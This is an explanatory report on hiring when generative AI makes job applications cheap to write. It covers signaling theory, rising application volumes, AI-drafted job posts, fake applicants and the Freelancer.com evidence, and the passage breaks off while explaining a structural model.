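# Hiring when job applications cost almost nothing to write: selection quality and what candidates can still signal

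## What does a job application tell an employer, and why does its cost matter?

A job application is a set of documents, usually a résumé and often a cover letter or short proposal, with which a person asks an employer for work. The employer uses it to estimate how well that person would do the job, which it cannot yet see. Writing a letter for a particular vacancy used to take an applicant hours and some skill. Generative AI such as ChatGPT can now write one in seconds. Economists have had a theory for half a century of why those hours mattered, and it specifies fairly exactly under what conditions losing them should damage hiring.

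The theory begins with *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which compares hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket. The employer does not know what a new worker can do, and may not find out for months, because the job takes time to learn or because a contract binds both sides. Until then, the employer can rely only on what it can observe. Spence divides these observable traits into indices, which an applicant cannot change, such as age or a criminal record, and signals, which an applicant can change at some cost. His main example of a signal was education, but a cover letter fits the definition even better, since the applicant can rewrite any of it before sending it.

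### The hiring funnel and its two errors

Employers narrow the field in steps, which recruiters call a funnel. A person or a program picks a shortlist from the applications, the people on it get interviews, one or a few of them get offers, and those who accept are hired. A callback is the employer's first positive response, such as a message or an invitation to interview. A letter that helps an applicant get interviews may not help them get offers, and getting either one does not show how well they will do the job.

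At every step the employer can make two errors. It can reject someone who would have done the job well, or advance someone who would not. Early in the process, only the second error can be corrected later. An interview can still screen out a weak candidate who reaches the shortlist, though it takes an hour of somebody's time, but no later step can recover a strong candidate whom the employer rejected at the first reading.

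Employers also notice hiring a poor worker far more than rejecting a good one. They see the poor hire at work every day, and the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, warns in *Assessment and Selection* that a single selection error can create problems for a whole work unit. Employers don't follow the careers of the applicants they reject. Spence described a version of this problem in which an employer whose beliefs keep some group of people out never gets the experience that would correct those beliefs.

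How strict an employer should be depends on the job. Allred (1991) explains in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* that an employer needs to keep the number of failures among its hires low when failure is expensive, but can accept many applicants when failure costs little.

One of three measures that help in judging how well a hiring funnel works is the selection ratio, the share of applicants the employer hires. Judd Kessler, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, writes in Knowledge at Wharton that firms sometimes sort through 250 or more candidates for one role, a selection ratio of 0.4% or less. A low ratio lets an employer be choosy, but that improves hiring only if the selection method helps predict who will do the job well. Choosing at random from 250 applicants produces no better a hire, on average, than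 choosing at random from five.

Validity is the correlation between the scores a selection method gives and later performance in the job, running from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). According to OPM's *Assessment Glossary*, researchers measure it directly by testing applicants and evaluating their performance later, usually after six months or more in the job. As a rule of thumb, the guide *Assessment Strategy* says that the validity of a single method rarely exceeds 0.50, and that 0.30 is already useful in most circumstances.

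Allred illustrates these numbers with invented data on 1,000 people, counting anyone above the middle of the performance scale as a success. With a validity of 0.52, 79% of people in the top band of test scores succeed, compared with 14% in the bottom band. With a validity of 0.19, the figures are 67% and 41%, so the test separates the two groups much less well. The validity coefficient alone doesn't show which kind of hiring error an employer is making. Allred constructs two tests that both have a validity of 0.65 but err in opposite ways. On one, high scorers all do well but low scorers' performance varies widely, so an employer with a high cutoff avoids bad hires but rejects many capable people. On the other, high scorers' performance is unpredictable, so some poor performers are hired at any cutoff.

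Screening accuracy is how closely an evaluator's judgement of applicants matches their true ability or expertise. An experimenter who already knows how skilled the participants are can measure it without anyone being hired. Validity instead compares the judgement with performance at work, where an able person may still do badly under a bad manager. In the economic models, accuracy is often the employer's only aim. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), for example, the employer's penalty is the square of the gap between its assessment and the applicant's real ability.

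### Why a signal needs a cost that differs

Spence's central claim is that employers can use a signal to distinguish able people from less able ones only if it costs able people less. Cost here includes time and mental strain as well as money. If everyone faces the same cost and reward, everyone makes the same choice, so employers can't use that choice to judge ability.

In Spence's example, workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2, and employers pay each worker what they believe that worker produces. A quantity *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least *y\** of education produces 2 and anyone with less produces 1. Workers then have reason to choose only 0 or *y\**. The less productive choose 0 if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and the more productive choose *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions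 hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. The employers' belief is then correct, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

The same reasoning applies to a cover letter. Suppose a job is worth 10 to any applicant, and 20% of applicants are able. Writing a tailored letter, one that responds closely to the job advertised, takes effort equivalent to 4 for an able applicant and 12 for a less able one. If the letter wins the job, an able applicant gains 6 overall. A less able applicant would lose 2, and so does not write one. An employer who sees a tailored letter can therefore be certain that an able applicant wrote it.

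Now suppose AI cuts the cost of writing a letter to 0.5 for both kinds of applicant. Everyone writes one, so the employer's estimate of the chance that a letter comes from an able person falls from 100% to 20%, which is what it would have guessed without reading anything.

Suppose the example has 100 applicants, 20 of them able, and 20 posts. Before AI, only the able applicants write letters, and they get all the posts. Afterwards all 100 write, and the employer can do no better than draw lots. It still fills 20 posts, but on average it hires 4 able people and 16 less able ones, and so rejects 16 able applicants. The total cost of the letters falls from 80 to 50. An able applicant's expected gain drops from 6 to 1.5 (a one-in-five chance of 10, less 0.5), while a less able applicant's rises from nothing to 1.5. Applicants as a group are better off, but the employer and the able applicants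 are worse off. Spence noticed something similar about education. With equal numbers in the two groups, every worker would do better if nobody signalled.

Applicants go on writing letters even when employers learn nothing from them, because an applicant without one would stand out. If the employer takes a missing letter as a sign of low ability, each applicant rationally pays 0.5 to avoid that judgement. Spence showed that such a job requirement can persist indefinitely while conveying no information.

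The employer's estimate may not fall immediately, either. In Spence's account, employers learn by hiring people, watching them work and revising their beliefs before the next round. An employer that still trusts letters in the first hiring season after they become easy to write will hire confidently and only later find out that four in five of its choices were wrong.

### When cheaper letters still separate people

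In the example, AI lowers the cost of writing a letter and also makes that cost the same for everyone. Had the cost fallen to 0.5 for able applicants and only to 11 for the rest, the letter would have distinguished between them as well as before and wasted less of people's time. A letter can signal ability only if writing an equally good one would cost a less able applicant more than the job is worth.

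Even when a given letter becomes easy to imitate, able applicants may be able to write a better one. Suppose each unit of quality costs an able applicant 1 and a less able one 3. If a convincing letter is worth 10 to an applicant, it must contain a little over 3.3 units to deter imitators, which costs the able applicant about 3.3. If AI reduces the cost per unit to 0.5 for the able applicant and 1 for the less able one, the letter must contain just over 10 units. It then costs the able applicant about 5, even though each unit costs less. Vaccari derives this effect in a full model, where easier imitation can raise the standard that able people have to meet without making it impossible for them to meet.

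Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a related result for early-career work that people can buy from an AI and submit as their own. The market can still learn everyone's ability. The most able people buy nothing and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than they did before it existed. But as the price of AI approaches zero, proving one's ability stops being worthwhile. Likewise, in the arithmetic above, the able applicant's total cost approaches 10, the entire value of the job, as the two unit costs approach each other.

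*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models how AI can stop a signal from revealing ability. Contestants in the model can put in creative effort, which is more productive for people with expertise, or routine effort, which AI makes more productive for everyone. Once AI is capable enough, they all rely on routine effort. The effort needed for a good result then no longer depends on ability, so everyone sends the same signal.

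A cover letter looks closer to the collapse than to the rising standard, if only because there is a limit to how good a page of text can be. Spence also anticipated this difficulty. Signaling requires a difference in cost, but it also requires a level of the signal that is worth reaching for able applicants and not for the others. If the best possible letter costs a less able applicant only 2, no letter can distinguish the two groups.

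### Ability, effort and interest

A real letter may contain evidence of at least three things, not just the one considered so far, and AI affects them differently.

Spence's argument is about ability, which shows in an application through effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) describe proposals on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for freelance work. In their account, abler workers find it easier to put effort into an application, so they put in more, and their proposals are better tailored on average. The employer sees only the text, and infers effort from the text and ability from the effort, with some error because effort does not always show. When a program writes the text, the employer can no longer infer effort from it.

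Kessler argues that a detailed letter used to show that a candidate was serious about a particular role, which matters to a firm wondering whether the person would put in the time and energy to succeed there. Unlike a signal of ability, this signal doesn't depend on the letter costing some applicants more than others. The cost only has to be high enough to deter people who aren't very interested. Suppose a letter costs every applicant 4, and the job is worth 10 to someone who wants it and 3 to someone applying on the off chance. Only the first will write. If the cost falls to 0.5, both will. An AI tool that makes letters quick to write could therefore wipe out the evidence of interest, even if it preserved every difference in writing skill.

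A letter can also reflect a skill that the employer has no use for. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, distinguish three qualities: those an employer can observe, such as credentials and work history; hidden qualities that matter for the job; and skill at producing impressive materials with little effort, which doesn't matter for the job. They give the example of a surgeon whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect skill at surgery. The more this application skill varies among applicants who otherwise look alike, the harder it is to tell from a strong application whether someone would do the job well.

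### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send. A letter that costs every candidate 0.5 is close to cheap talk, because the cost is the same whatever the candidate's ability, so an employer learns little about ability from the fact that someone sent one.

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company that will place a worker named Sally in either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only if she had the ability for it, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the company learns nothing from her answer. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's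 can still communicate, but only by indicating a range in which the truth lies.

Employers have little reason to believe most of what a cover letter says, because nearly everyone who applies wants to make a good impression. But some of it is about fit rather than merit. An applicant who would hate night shifts has good reason to say so, and the employer has good reason to believe it, whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence.

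### Writing better and sending more

AI makes it easier to write a good application and easier to send many. People often conflate these two effects, but either can occur without the other. A tool that improves the prose of people who apply for one job a month changes what employers can learn from their letters, but not how many letters they send. A one-click apply button on a job board increases the number of applications without changing what employers can learn from each one.

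In the example above, only the cost of a tailored letter fell. The employer still had 100 applicants, but their letters had become alike. Reading faster would not have helped, because even after reading all 100 letters the employer would still put each applicant's chance of being able at 20%. Suppose instead that tailored letters keep their old costs of 4 and 12 while a bare application becomes free to send. The 20 letters from able people remain perfectly informative, but they are now among perhaps 1,000 applications, and an employer with time to open 50 will miss most of them. Faster reading would help a great deal with this problem, which economists call congestion.

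Generative AI makes it easier both to tailor an application and to send many of them. Kessler notes that a candidate can now generate and send hundreds of tailored letters by pressing a button or two. Employers therefore lose two signs of interest, because a tailored letter no longer shows that the candidate spent time on this employer, and an application no longer shows that the candidate passed over other employers to send it.

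## How many more applications are there, and what does a larger pool do by itself?

Most figures on application volume come from firms that sell recruiting software and count the applications their customers receive. The most detailed series is from Ashby, many of whose customers are technology companies. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, analysed 109 million applications for 247,000 jobs between January 2021 and March 2026 and found that Ashby's customers now get 291 applications per hire. The report gives the early-2021 figure as roughly 100 in its text and 121 in its chart, so the increase was between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold. The figure peaked at 319 in the last quarter of 2024.

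The odds for someone applying online have worsened less than that. As Perry explains in *EMEA Recruiter Productivity*, a companion report on Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the measure counts only inbound applications, which people send themselves through a careers page or job board. It divides them by all hires, including people whom recruiters approached or employees recommended. Inbound applicants got 38% of the jobs in early 2021 and 52% in early 2026. The chance that an inbound application led to a job therefore fell by about half rather than two-thirds, from 0.31–0.38% to 0.18%.

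Applicants per open role on LinkedIn have doubled since spring 2022, according to *‘It feels challenging to break through’* (Munis, 2026). National figures are similar, at 1.9 times as many in Australia (People Matters, *Australian recruiters struggle as talent shortage deepens despite applicant surge*) and more than twice as many in Britain (City AM, *UK job applicants double amid AI-driven squeeze*). LinkedIn has also reported how many applications it receives per minute, which was 11,000 in June 2025 (The Star, 2025, *AI sludge has entered the job search*, reprinted from the New York Times) but nearly 9,500 that October (Caldwell, 2025, *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say*). Both articles put growth over the previous year at more than 45%. The rate per minute is a poor measure of competition for any one job, since it also rises when the site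 gains users or vacancies.

Three other vendors publish application counts, each calculated on a different basis. HR Dive (2026) reports counts from Employ, whose data cover industries from software to retail and manufacturing. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post for job seekers, reports Workday's counts, and Fortune (2026) reports Greenhouse's.

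| Firm | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Inbound applications per hire, average | 100 to 121 (early 2021) | 291 (early 2026) | Perry |
| Employ | Applications per job, average | 207 (2024) | 258 (2025) | HR Dive |
| Greenhouse | Applicants per advertised job, average | none given | 254 (July 2026) | Fortune |
| Workday | Applicants per filled role, median | 58 (2025) | 69 (October 2026) | Past the Bots |

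Workday's figure is probably so low largely because it is a median, whereas averages are pulled up by a few jobs that attract enormous numbers of people. The founder of one New York startup told The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, that it received 23,000 applications for eight jobs in 30 days. In *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026), Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, says that most applicants are chasing the same famous companies. Fame can't be the whole explanation, though, because Employ finds more applications per job at small businesses (312) than at large ones (208).

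The newest figures differ on whether application volume is still rising. Ashby's figure has fallen slightly since late 2024. On Wellfound, a job site for startups, applications per job peaked in January 2025 and then fell by 10%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Workday's figure is still rising, and it rose by 40% in a year in technology and media, so the mix of industries doesn't explain the difference.

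### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Much of the increase in applications came too early for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to have caused it. In *Applications Per Job*, Codell (2023) studied 13 million applications, mostly to US technology companies, and found that the number arriving per job each week roughly tripled between January 2021 and April 2023. Codell attributed the increase to a shortage of openings and to layoffs that hit 150,000 American technology workers in 2022. Ashby updated the comparison in February 2024 and found that the increase from January 2021 to January 2024 was 3-fold for business roles and 2.6-fold for technical ones, so ChatGPT's first full year had produced no lasting increase in that measure.

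The doubling LinkedIn reports is also measured from a date before ChatGPT's release. In February 2023, a LinkedIn economist quoted in Fortune (2023) was already describing a gradual decline in openings per active applicant and treated it as a sign of a cooling economy. The cooling lasted. *Job-Seekers Find the Market ‘Challenging to Break Through’* (Shibu, 2026) reports that US employers had 7.1 million openings at the end of November 2025, the second-lowest level in five years. According to AI Directory, LinkedIn executive Blake Lawit has said that hiring is down about 20% since 2022 and that interest rates are a bigger reason than AI.

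A rough calculation suggests that weak hiring explains only part of the rise in applications per hire. Hiring among customers of Gem, another recruiting-software firm, is still 30% below its 2021 level, according to Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*. If the number of applications stayed the same, 30% fewer hires would raise applications per hire by 43%. If Ashby's customers cut hiring by the same proportion, the remaining 1.7-fold to 2-fold increase must come from people sending more applications. AI is only one possible reason. People who have lost their jobs apply more than people who have not, and they keep applying for longer when few employers are hiring. One-click application buttons, which don't need AI, also spread during these years.

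Technical jobs in the Americas draw 610 inbound applications per hire, compared with 254 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The gap for business jobs is much smaller, at 229 compared with 170. AI alone is unlikely to explain the large gap in technical jobs, since applicants in London and San Francisco can use the same chatbots. The American technology layoffs are a better explanation.

The growth since 2024 is harder to explain by a shortage of jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that applications through Workday rose 31% in the first half of that year, while openings rose 7%. LinkedIn's 45% increase in total applications came later. In *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025), Paddy Lambros, formerly talent director at the investment firm Atomico, describes companies that suddenly had four to five times as many applications as a month before, most of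 them with nearly identical CVs. Software could cause such a rapid increase, but a recession doesn't. Chait describes tools costing about $20 that apply automatically to every job on Greenhouse.

These are anecdotes, and Perry calls the effect of AI on volume a qualitative signal rather than a hard statistic. No study seems to have measured how much each cause contributed to the rise. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines the rollout of an AI cover-letter tool in a single online market, where researchers can separate the effect of AI from that of the economy, but it focuses mainly on what the letters reveal. The most likely explanation is that layoffs and weak hiring started the increase and that AI has helped to sustain it since about 2024.

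### What tripling the pool is worth

Whatever the cause, more applicants ought to be good for an employer. Suppose an employer scores every applicant and hires the one with the highest score, and that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best of 100 applicants will score, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 300 will score 2.88. Only part of a high score carries over into performance at work, and validity gives the size of that part:

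expected performance of the hire = validity × expected best score

With a validity of 0.30, which is considered useful under the federal guidance described earlier, the hire's expected performance is 0.75 standard deviations above the average applicant's with 100 applicants and 0.86 with 300. Tripling the pool increases this advantage by about 15% at any level of validity, as long as validity stays the same. If validity falls by 13%, from 0.30 to 0.26, the improvement disappears.

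That margin is small, and it shrinks as pools grow. Going from 10 applicants to 30 improves the expected hire by 33%, while going from 300 to 900 improves it by less than 12%. The rise from 121 to 291 in Ashby's chart improves it by 11%. An employer who spends two minutes on each application also needs nearly seven hours to read 200 extra ones.

The calculation assumes that the extra applicants are as good as the original ones. If 200 newcomers join the original 100 but score one standard deviation lower on average, hardly any of them will beat the best of the first group. The expected best score rises only from 2.51 to 2.54, about as much as it would if eight more people like the original 100 applied.

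It also assumes that the employer reads every application. If all 300 applicants are equally good and the employer reads 100 applications at random, the expected best score is 2.51, the same as before the pool grew. But if 200 of the applicants are the weaker newcomers, a random 100 will include only about 33 of the original applicants, and the expected best score falls to 2.13. That is about 15% lower than before the pool grew, even though the employer judges applications just as accurately.

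Which case is closest to the truth depends on who the extra applicants are, and there is little evidence on that. Two-thirds of the recruiters in LinkedIn's survey said qualified people had become harder to find, which would be surprising if the extra applicants were as good as the rest. Lambros says that many of the applicants who reached an interview weren't sure what the company did. But Perry notes that the share of interviewed candidates who get an offer for business roles has more than doubled since early 2023, to 10.4%, and takes this as a sign that employers are interviewing the right people. Yet the same report finds that employers interview 36% more people per business hire than in 2021, and 52% more per technical hire. That is hard to reconcile with better shortlists, and neither offer rates nor interviews per hire measure how well people did the job.

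There is better evidence that some applications go unread. Orosz (2026), in *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, found recruiters who had given up on inbound applications because AI-written ones filled their inboxes. These recruiters can't be typical, since more than half of hires at Ashby's customers still come from inbound applications. Because some applications go unread, Galdin and Silbert distinguish between all applications in their Freelancer.com data and those that employers considered.

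### Congestion

Under congestion, each new application lowers the chance that employers read the others. If one more person applies to the employer who reads 100 of 300 applications at random, the newcomer has a 100 in 301 chance, about 33%, of being read. Each of the other 300 applicants loses about a tenth of a percentage point. Those losses are too small for any of them to notice, but they add up to exactly what the newcomer gained. The employer is no better off unless the newcomer is better than the existing applicants.

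Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than the person who causes it. It gives everyone a reason to send too many applications. Suppose all the job seekers in a market double the number they send. Each employer now gets 600 and still reads 100, so the chance that an application is read falls from one in three to one in six. Each applicant does twice the work to have the same number of applications read. No one can safely go back to the old number, because they would then have half as many read as everyone else.

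When job seekers respond to low odds of success by applying for more jobs, they lower the odds again, a cycle that Chait calls a "doom loop". The effort of applying used to limit this cycle, but AI has removed most of that effort, so job seekers now have little reason not to apply more. Nearly half of them say they apply for more jobs to get past employers' AI filters, according to Shibu.

One drawback for applicants is that employers stop replying. *Job seekers aren't imagining things* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that this happened to more than half of job seekers within the past year, the highest share in three years. In 2021, 7% to 8% of applications to employers that use Ashby led to an interview. The rate is now 4.7% for business roles and 3.6% for technical ones.

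The main burden on employers has been more interviewing. The average technical hire now takes 23.3 hours of interviews across all candidates, up from 18 in 2021, and the average business hire takes 12.2, up from 10.5. It is less clear that hiring takes longer. An executive at the job site Indeed told Axios, for *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't*, that filling a job takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic. But in Ashby's data, time to hire has barely changed since 2021, and in Employ's, time to fill a job fell slightly in 2025, from 68 days to 64.

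The average recruiter doesn't look overwhelmed either. Ashby's recruiters make about 7.3 hires a quarter. At 291 applications per hire, that comes to about 2,100 applications a quarter, or 33 per working day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a little over an hour a day. But applications don't arrive evenly. The Star reports that Katie Tanner, a human-resources consultant in Utah, posted a remote job on LinkedIn that asked for only three years of experience. It drew 400 applications in 12 hours and more than 1,200 within days, when Tanner took the advertisement down. Three months later, Tanner was still working through them.

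Better information for applicants can relieve this a little. LinkedIn shows paying members how well their qualifications match a job, and says this has cut their applications to poorly matched jobs by 10% in the United States. Employers and platforms could also cap applications or charge for them.

### The same problem on the employers' side

Writing a job advertisement also takes effort, which deters employers who aren't serious about hiring. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, tested what happens when AI reduces that effort. They ran their experiment in mid-2023 on a website where businesses hire remote workers for anything from short gigs to full-time positions. The site offered randomly selected first-time employers an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that turned a two-sentence description into a full draft. About 75% accepted, and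 most posted the draft without editing it, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

Employers with access to the assistant spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches between employers and workers did not rise. Posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which roughly cancels the extra posts (1.19 × 0.85 is about 1.01). Wiles and Horton attribute the lower hiring rate to the additional jobs coming from employers less intent on hiring, some of whom only wanted to see who was available, and to the posts being more generic. Where an employer might have asked for four years of experience with particular programming languages, the AI tended to produce a request for an experienced go-getter with a background in software.

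The experiment also showed that AI drafting made a post's length less useful as a signal. Among employers without the assistant, those who spent longer on a post wrote a longer one and attracted more applicants, who could reasonably take its length as a sign that the employer was serious. AI drafts were all about the same length, and the ones employers had spent the least time on drew more applicants, so people were putting effort into the jobs least likely to exist. The researchers estimate that, for each post, job seekers lost six times as much as employers saved in writing time.

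The site chose at random who got the assistant, so the state of the economy can't explain these results, though it could explain the rise in applications. The results come from one website, first-time employers and a model that is now old. But they show that a writing tool can increase activity in a market by nearly a fifth without producing any additional hires. Wiles has suggested charging employers a small sum for each AI-drafted post.

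Job seekers seem to have noticed that many advertisements aren't serious. Greenhouse estimates from its own data that employers aren't actively trying to fill 18% to 22% of the jobs posted in a typical quarter. In Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025), only half of the 2,918 candidates trusted that the jobs they were applying for were legitimate. Applicants who suspect that one job in five isn't real have another reason to apply for more jobs.

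### Fake and impersonated applicants

Some of the additional applications come from fake applicants or from people pretending to be someone else. In *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, Losowsky (2026) reports that The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, advertised for an engineer and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. Different applicants shared the same phone numbers and email addresses. Many explained why they wanted the job in the same four sentences, which paraphrased the site's own pages in the same order. One claimed to have built The Markup's website. Losowsky took the advertisement off three large job boards in less than a day and found applicants through the organisation's own outreach instead. Few suspicious applications arrived after that.

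One candidate got further. Losowsky knew somebody at a company on the candidate's résumé, who confirmed the employment and recommended the person highly. On the video call, the candidate was evasive and said it was freezing in Morrisville, North Carolina, when it was 82 degrees Fahrenheit there that day. Losowsky sent a screenshot to the contact, who replied that this was not the person they had hired. A reference check alone would have passed the impostor, because the reference was real but was for someone else.

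The case shows what can happen to an employer, but not how often it happens. Most available figures don't measure that either, because they come from surveys of what recruiters believe. Greenhouse, which sells AI interviews and recommends them as the remedy for fake applications, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries in late 2026. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 90% believed they had turned away real candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated, and 34% said it happened often. But employers seldom find out whether someone they rejected was real. An employer who had made one such mistake in a thousand applications could also truthfully answer yes, so the 90% is compatible with almost any rate of fakes.

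Surveys also group very different things under "fraud". In another Greenhouse report, 86% of recruiters had caught or suspected candidate fraud in the past 12 months, but what they observed included fake references (51%) and exaggerated CVs (35%), according to FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing*. People exaggerated on their CVs long before ChatGPT. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 18% of hiring managers reported deepfakes (AI-generated faces or voices), which is again a share of managers, not applicants.

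The best-known figure, that one applicant in four could be fake by 2028, is a forecast the research firm Gartner made in April 2025. Some of the threat is certainly real. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced indictments over a scheme to place North Korean nationals in remote IT jobs at American companies. The trend is less certain. Perry names fraudulent applications as one cause of rising volume worldwide, but recruiters in Europe, the Middle East and Africa told Ashby that fake candidates had begun to subside there. Measuring the rate would require verifying the identities of a random sample of applicants, and no one appears to have published such a study.

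Employers have responded mainly by adding human interviews. In the late-2026 survey, 57% had added another one because of AI-driven applications. In the UK and Ireland, 90% of employers had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and 49% of those had added a human interview (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). A year earlier, 39% of US hiring managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to verify that candidates were genuine, according to HR Dive. Software can check applicants earlier and more cheaply. Ashby, for example, flags those whose location, internet address and email don't fit together.

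How much such a filter harms honest applicants depends on how common fakes are, which nobody knows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are fake, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the real ones. It will flag 45 fakes and about 48 real people, so if the employer rejects everyone flagged, more than half of those rejected will be genuine. If 250 of the 1,000 were fake, as in Gartner's forecast, the same filter would flag 225 fakes and about 38 real people. If the true rate is 5%, an employer that believes the forecast will trust its filter far more than it should. It could instead ask the people flagged to prove who they are, which would take 93 short checks in the first case and keep the 48 real applicants under consideration.

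## What happened on Freelancer.com when AI began writing the proposals?

Much of the best evidence on hiring when applications take little effort to write comes from Freelancer.com, where people and businesses hire strangers for small online tasks. An employer posts a job with a budget, and workers reply with a bid (the price they would charge) and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The site ranks the applications, mostly by each worker's record there, and the employer hires one worker or nobody. Afterwards the employer can rate the work from one to five stars. The site stores every proposal, click and rating, so researchers can see what a worker wrote, how long it took to write, whether the worker won the job and how the job turned out.

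In April 2023 Freelancer.com added a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Two teams of economists have studied the results. Galdin and Silbert follow the site from January 2021 to July 2024 and estimate who would get the work if proposals carried no information. Cui, Dias and Ye, in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, focus on the months around the launch.

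The first project began before ChatGPT was released. The pair started examining the data in January 2022 and had already noticed that detailed proposals tended to win, according to *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Tuck, Galdin's business school at Dartmouth.

### Scoring the proposals

Galdin and Silbert chose similar jobs so that differences between applications would come mainly from the workers. They kept coding jobs with a fixed price and a budget of $30 to $250, which left about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. About 33,000 of the jobs predate ChatGPT's release.

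To measure tailoring, the researchers had an AI model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score proposals from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five job-specific criteria covered whether the worker had read the post, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood the difficulty, and offered a plan or a relevant question. The other four, which a generic proposal could also meet, were relevant skills, evidence of experience, clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific criteria counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it differed by less than 4% from another that the same worker sent. The total ran from 0 to 18. In a small sample that people also scored, the model disagreed with a human reader no more than two human readers disagreed with each other.

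The measure of effort is the time between a worker's first click on the job post and submitting an application. Before ChatGPT, the average was 1.47 minutes, and half of the applications took less than 42 seconds. The measure is available for only about 70% of applications, probably because some workers use software that reads job posts without clicking on them.

A minute or two of effort, far less than the hours a cover letter can take, was enough to make proposals informative, because many workers didn't spend even that long.

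### What tailoring was worth, before and after

Employers on the site often pass over the cheapest bid, and before ChatGPT they would pay more for a tailored proposal. One standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26 would have, on jobs where the average winning bid was $113. That estimate covers only the applications an employer probably looked at, about 12 per job. Employers valued attention to their own job far more than polish. An increase of one standard deviation on the five job-specific criteria was worth $27, compared with $7 on the four general ones.

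By the spring of 2024 most of these relationships had changed. The table gives Galdin and Silbert's estimates, with the effects of doubling the time calculated from their coefficients.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more reputation | $28 | $46 |
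| Change in tailoring score when the same worker spends twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the site's AI tool, −0.24 with it |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | none |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job when a worker spends twice as long applying | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

The fall from $26 to $15 understates the change, because scores had also spread out. One standard deviation was 3.0 points before ChatGPT and 4.6 points in 2024, so the value of each point fell by almost two-thirds. The wider spread also shows that AI did not make all proposals look the same. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points, and employers still received plenty of generic ones. Employers could tell the two kinds apart as easily as before, but they could no longer learn much about the worker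 from the difference.

Tailoring had been useful to employers because it reflected effort, and effort went with good work. When workers wrote without AI, spending more time produced a more tailored proposal, even among proposals by the same person. With the AI tool, proposals that took longer scored slightly lower on tailoring. In 2024, workers who spent longer applying were still more likely to finish the job with five stars, by nearly as much as before, but employers could no longer use tailoring to identify them.

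Another possible explanation is that employers read proposals less carefully because applications per job rose from 29 to 63. There were more workers, including many more who had never won a job on the site, while employers posted only about 4% fewer jobs a month than before ChatGPT. But hurried reading can't easily explain why tailoring stopped predicting five-star work among the workers employers hired. That result rests on only 1,659 jobs, but it is precise enough to rule out a link even a third as strong as the old one.

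### How the model infers ability

These comparisons don't show who lost work. Workers hired in 2024 could have differed from earlier ones for reasons unrelated to proposals. AI may have made some coders more productive, or taken over simple tasks that employers used to post. To isolate the effect of proposals, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed proposals from the model.

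Each worker in the model has two hidden traits. One is ability at the job. The other is cost, the lowest payment for which the worker would take it. As in Spence's theory, effort costs an abler worker less:

cost of effort = *e*² / (2 × exp(*a*))

Here *e* is the time a worker spends on the proposal and *a* is the worker's ability. The employer guesses ability from the tailoring score, which is an imperfect measure of effort, and considers that guess along with the price and visible traits such as reputation and country.

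The estimation works backwards from what people did. It first uses the hiring data to measure how a worker's chance of winning depends on the bid and the time spent. Suppose a bid of $100 wins 2% of the time, and each extra dollar lowers that chance by 0.04 percentage points. A higher bid pays more but wins less often, and $100 is the best choice only for a worker who makes a $50 profit on the job (2 divided by 0.04). That worker's cost must therefore be $50.

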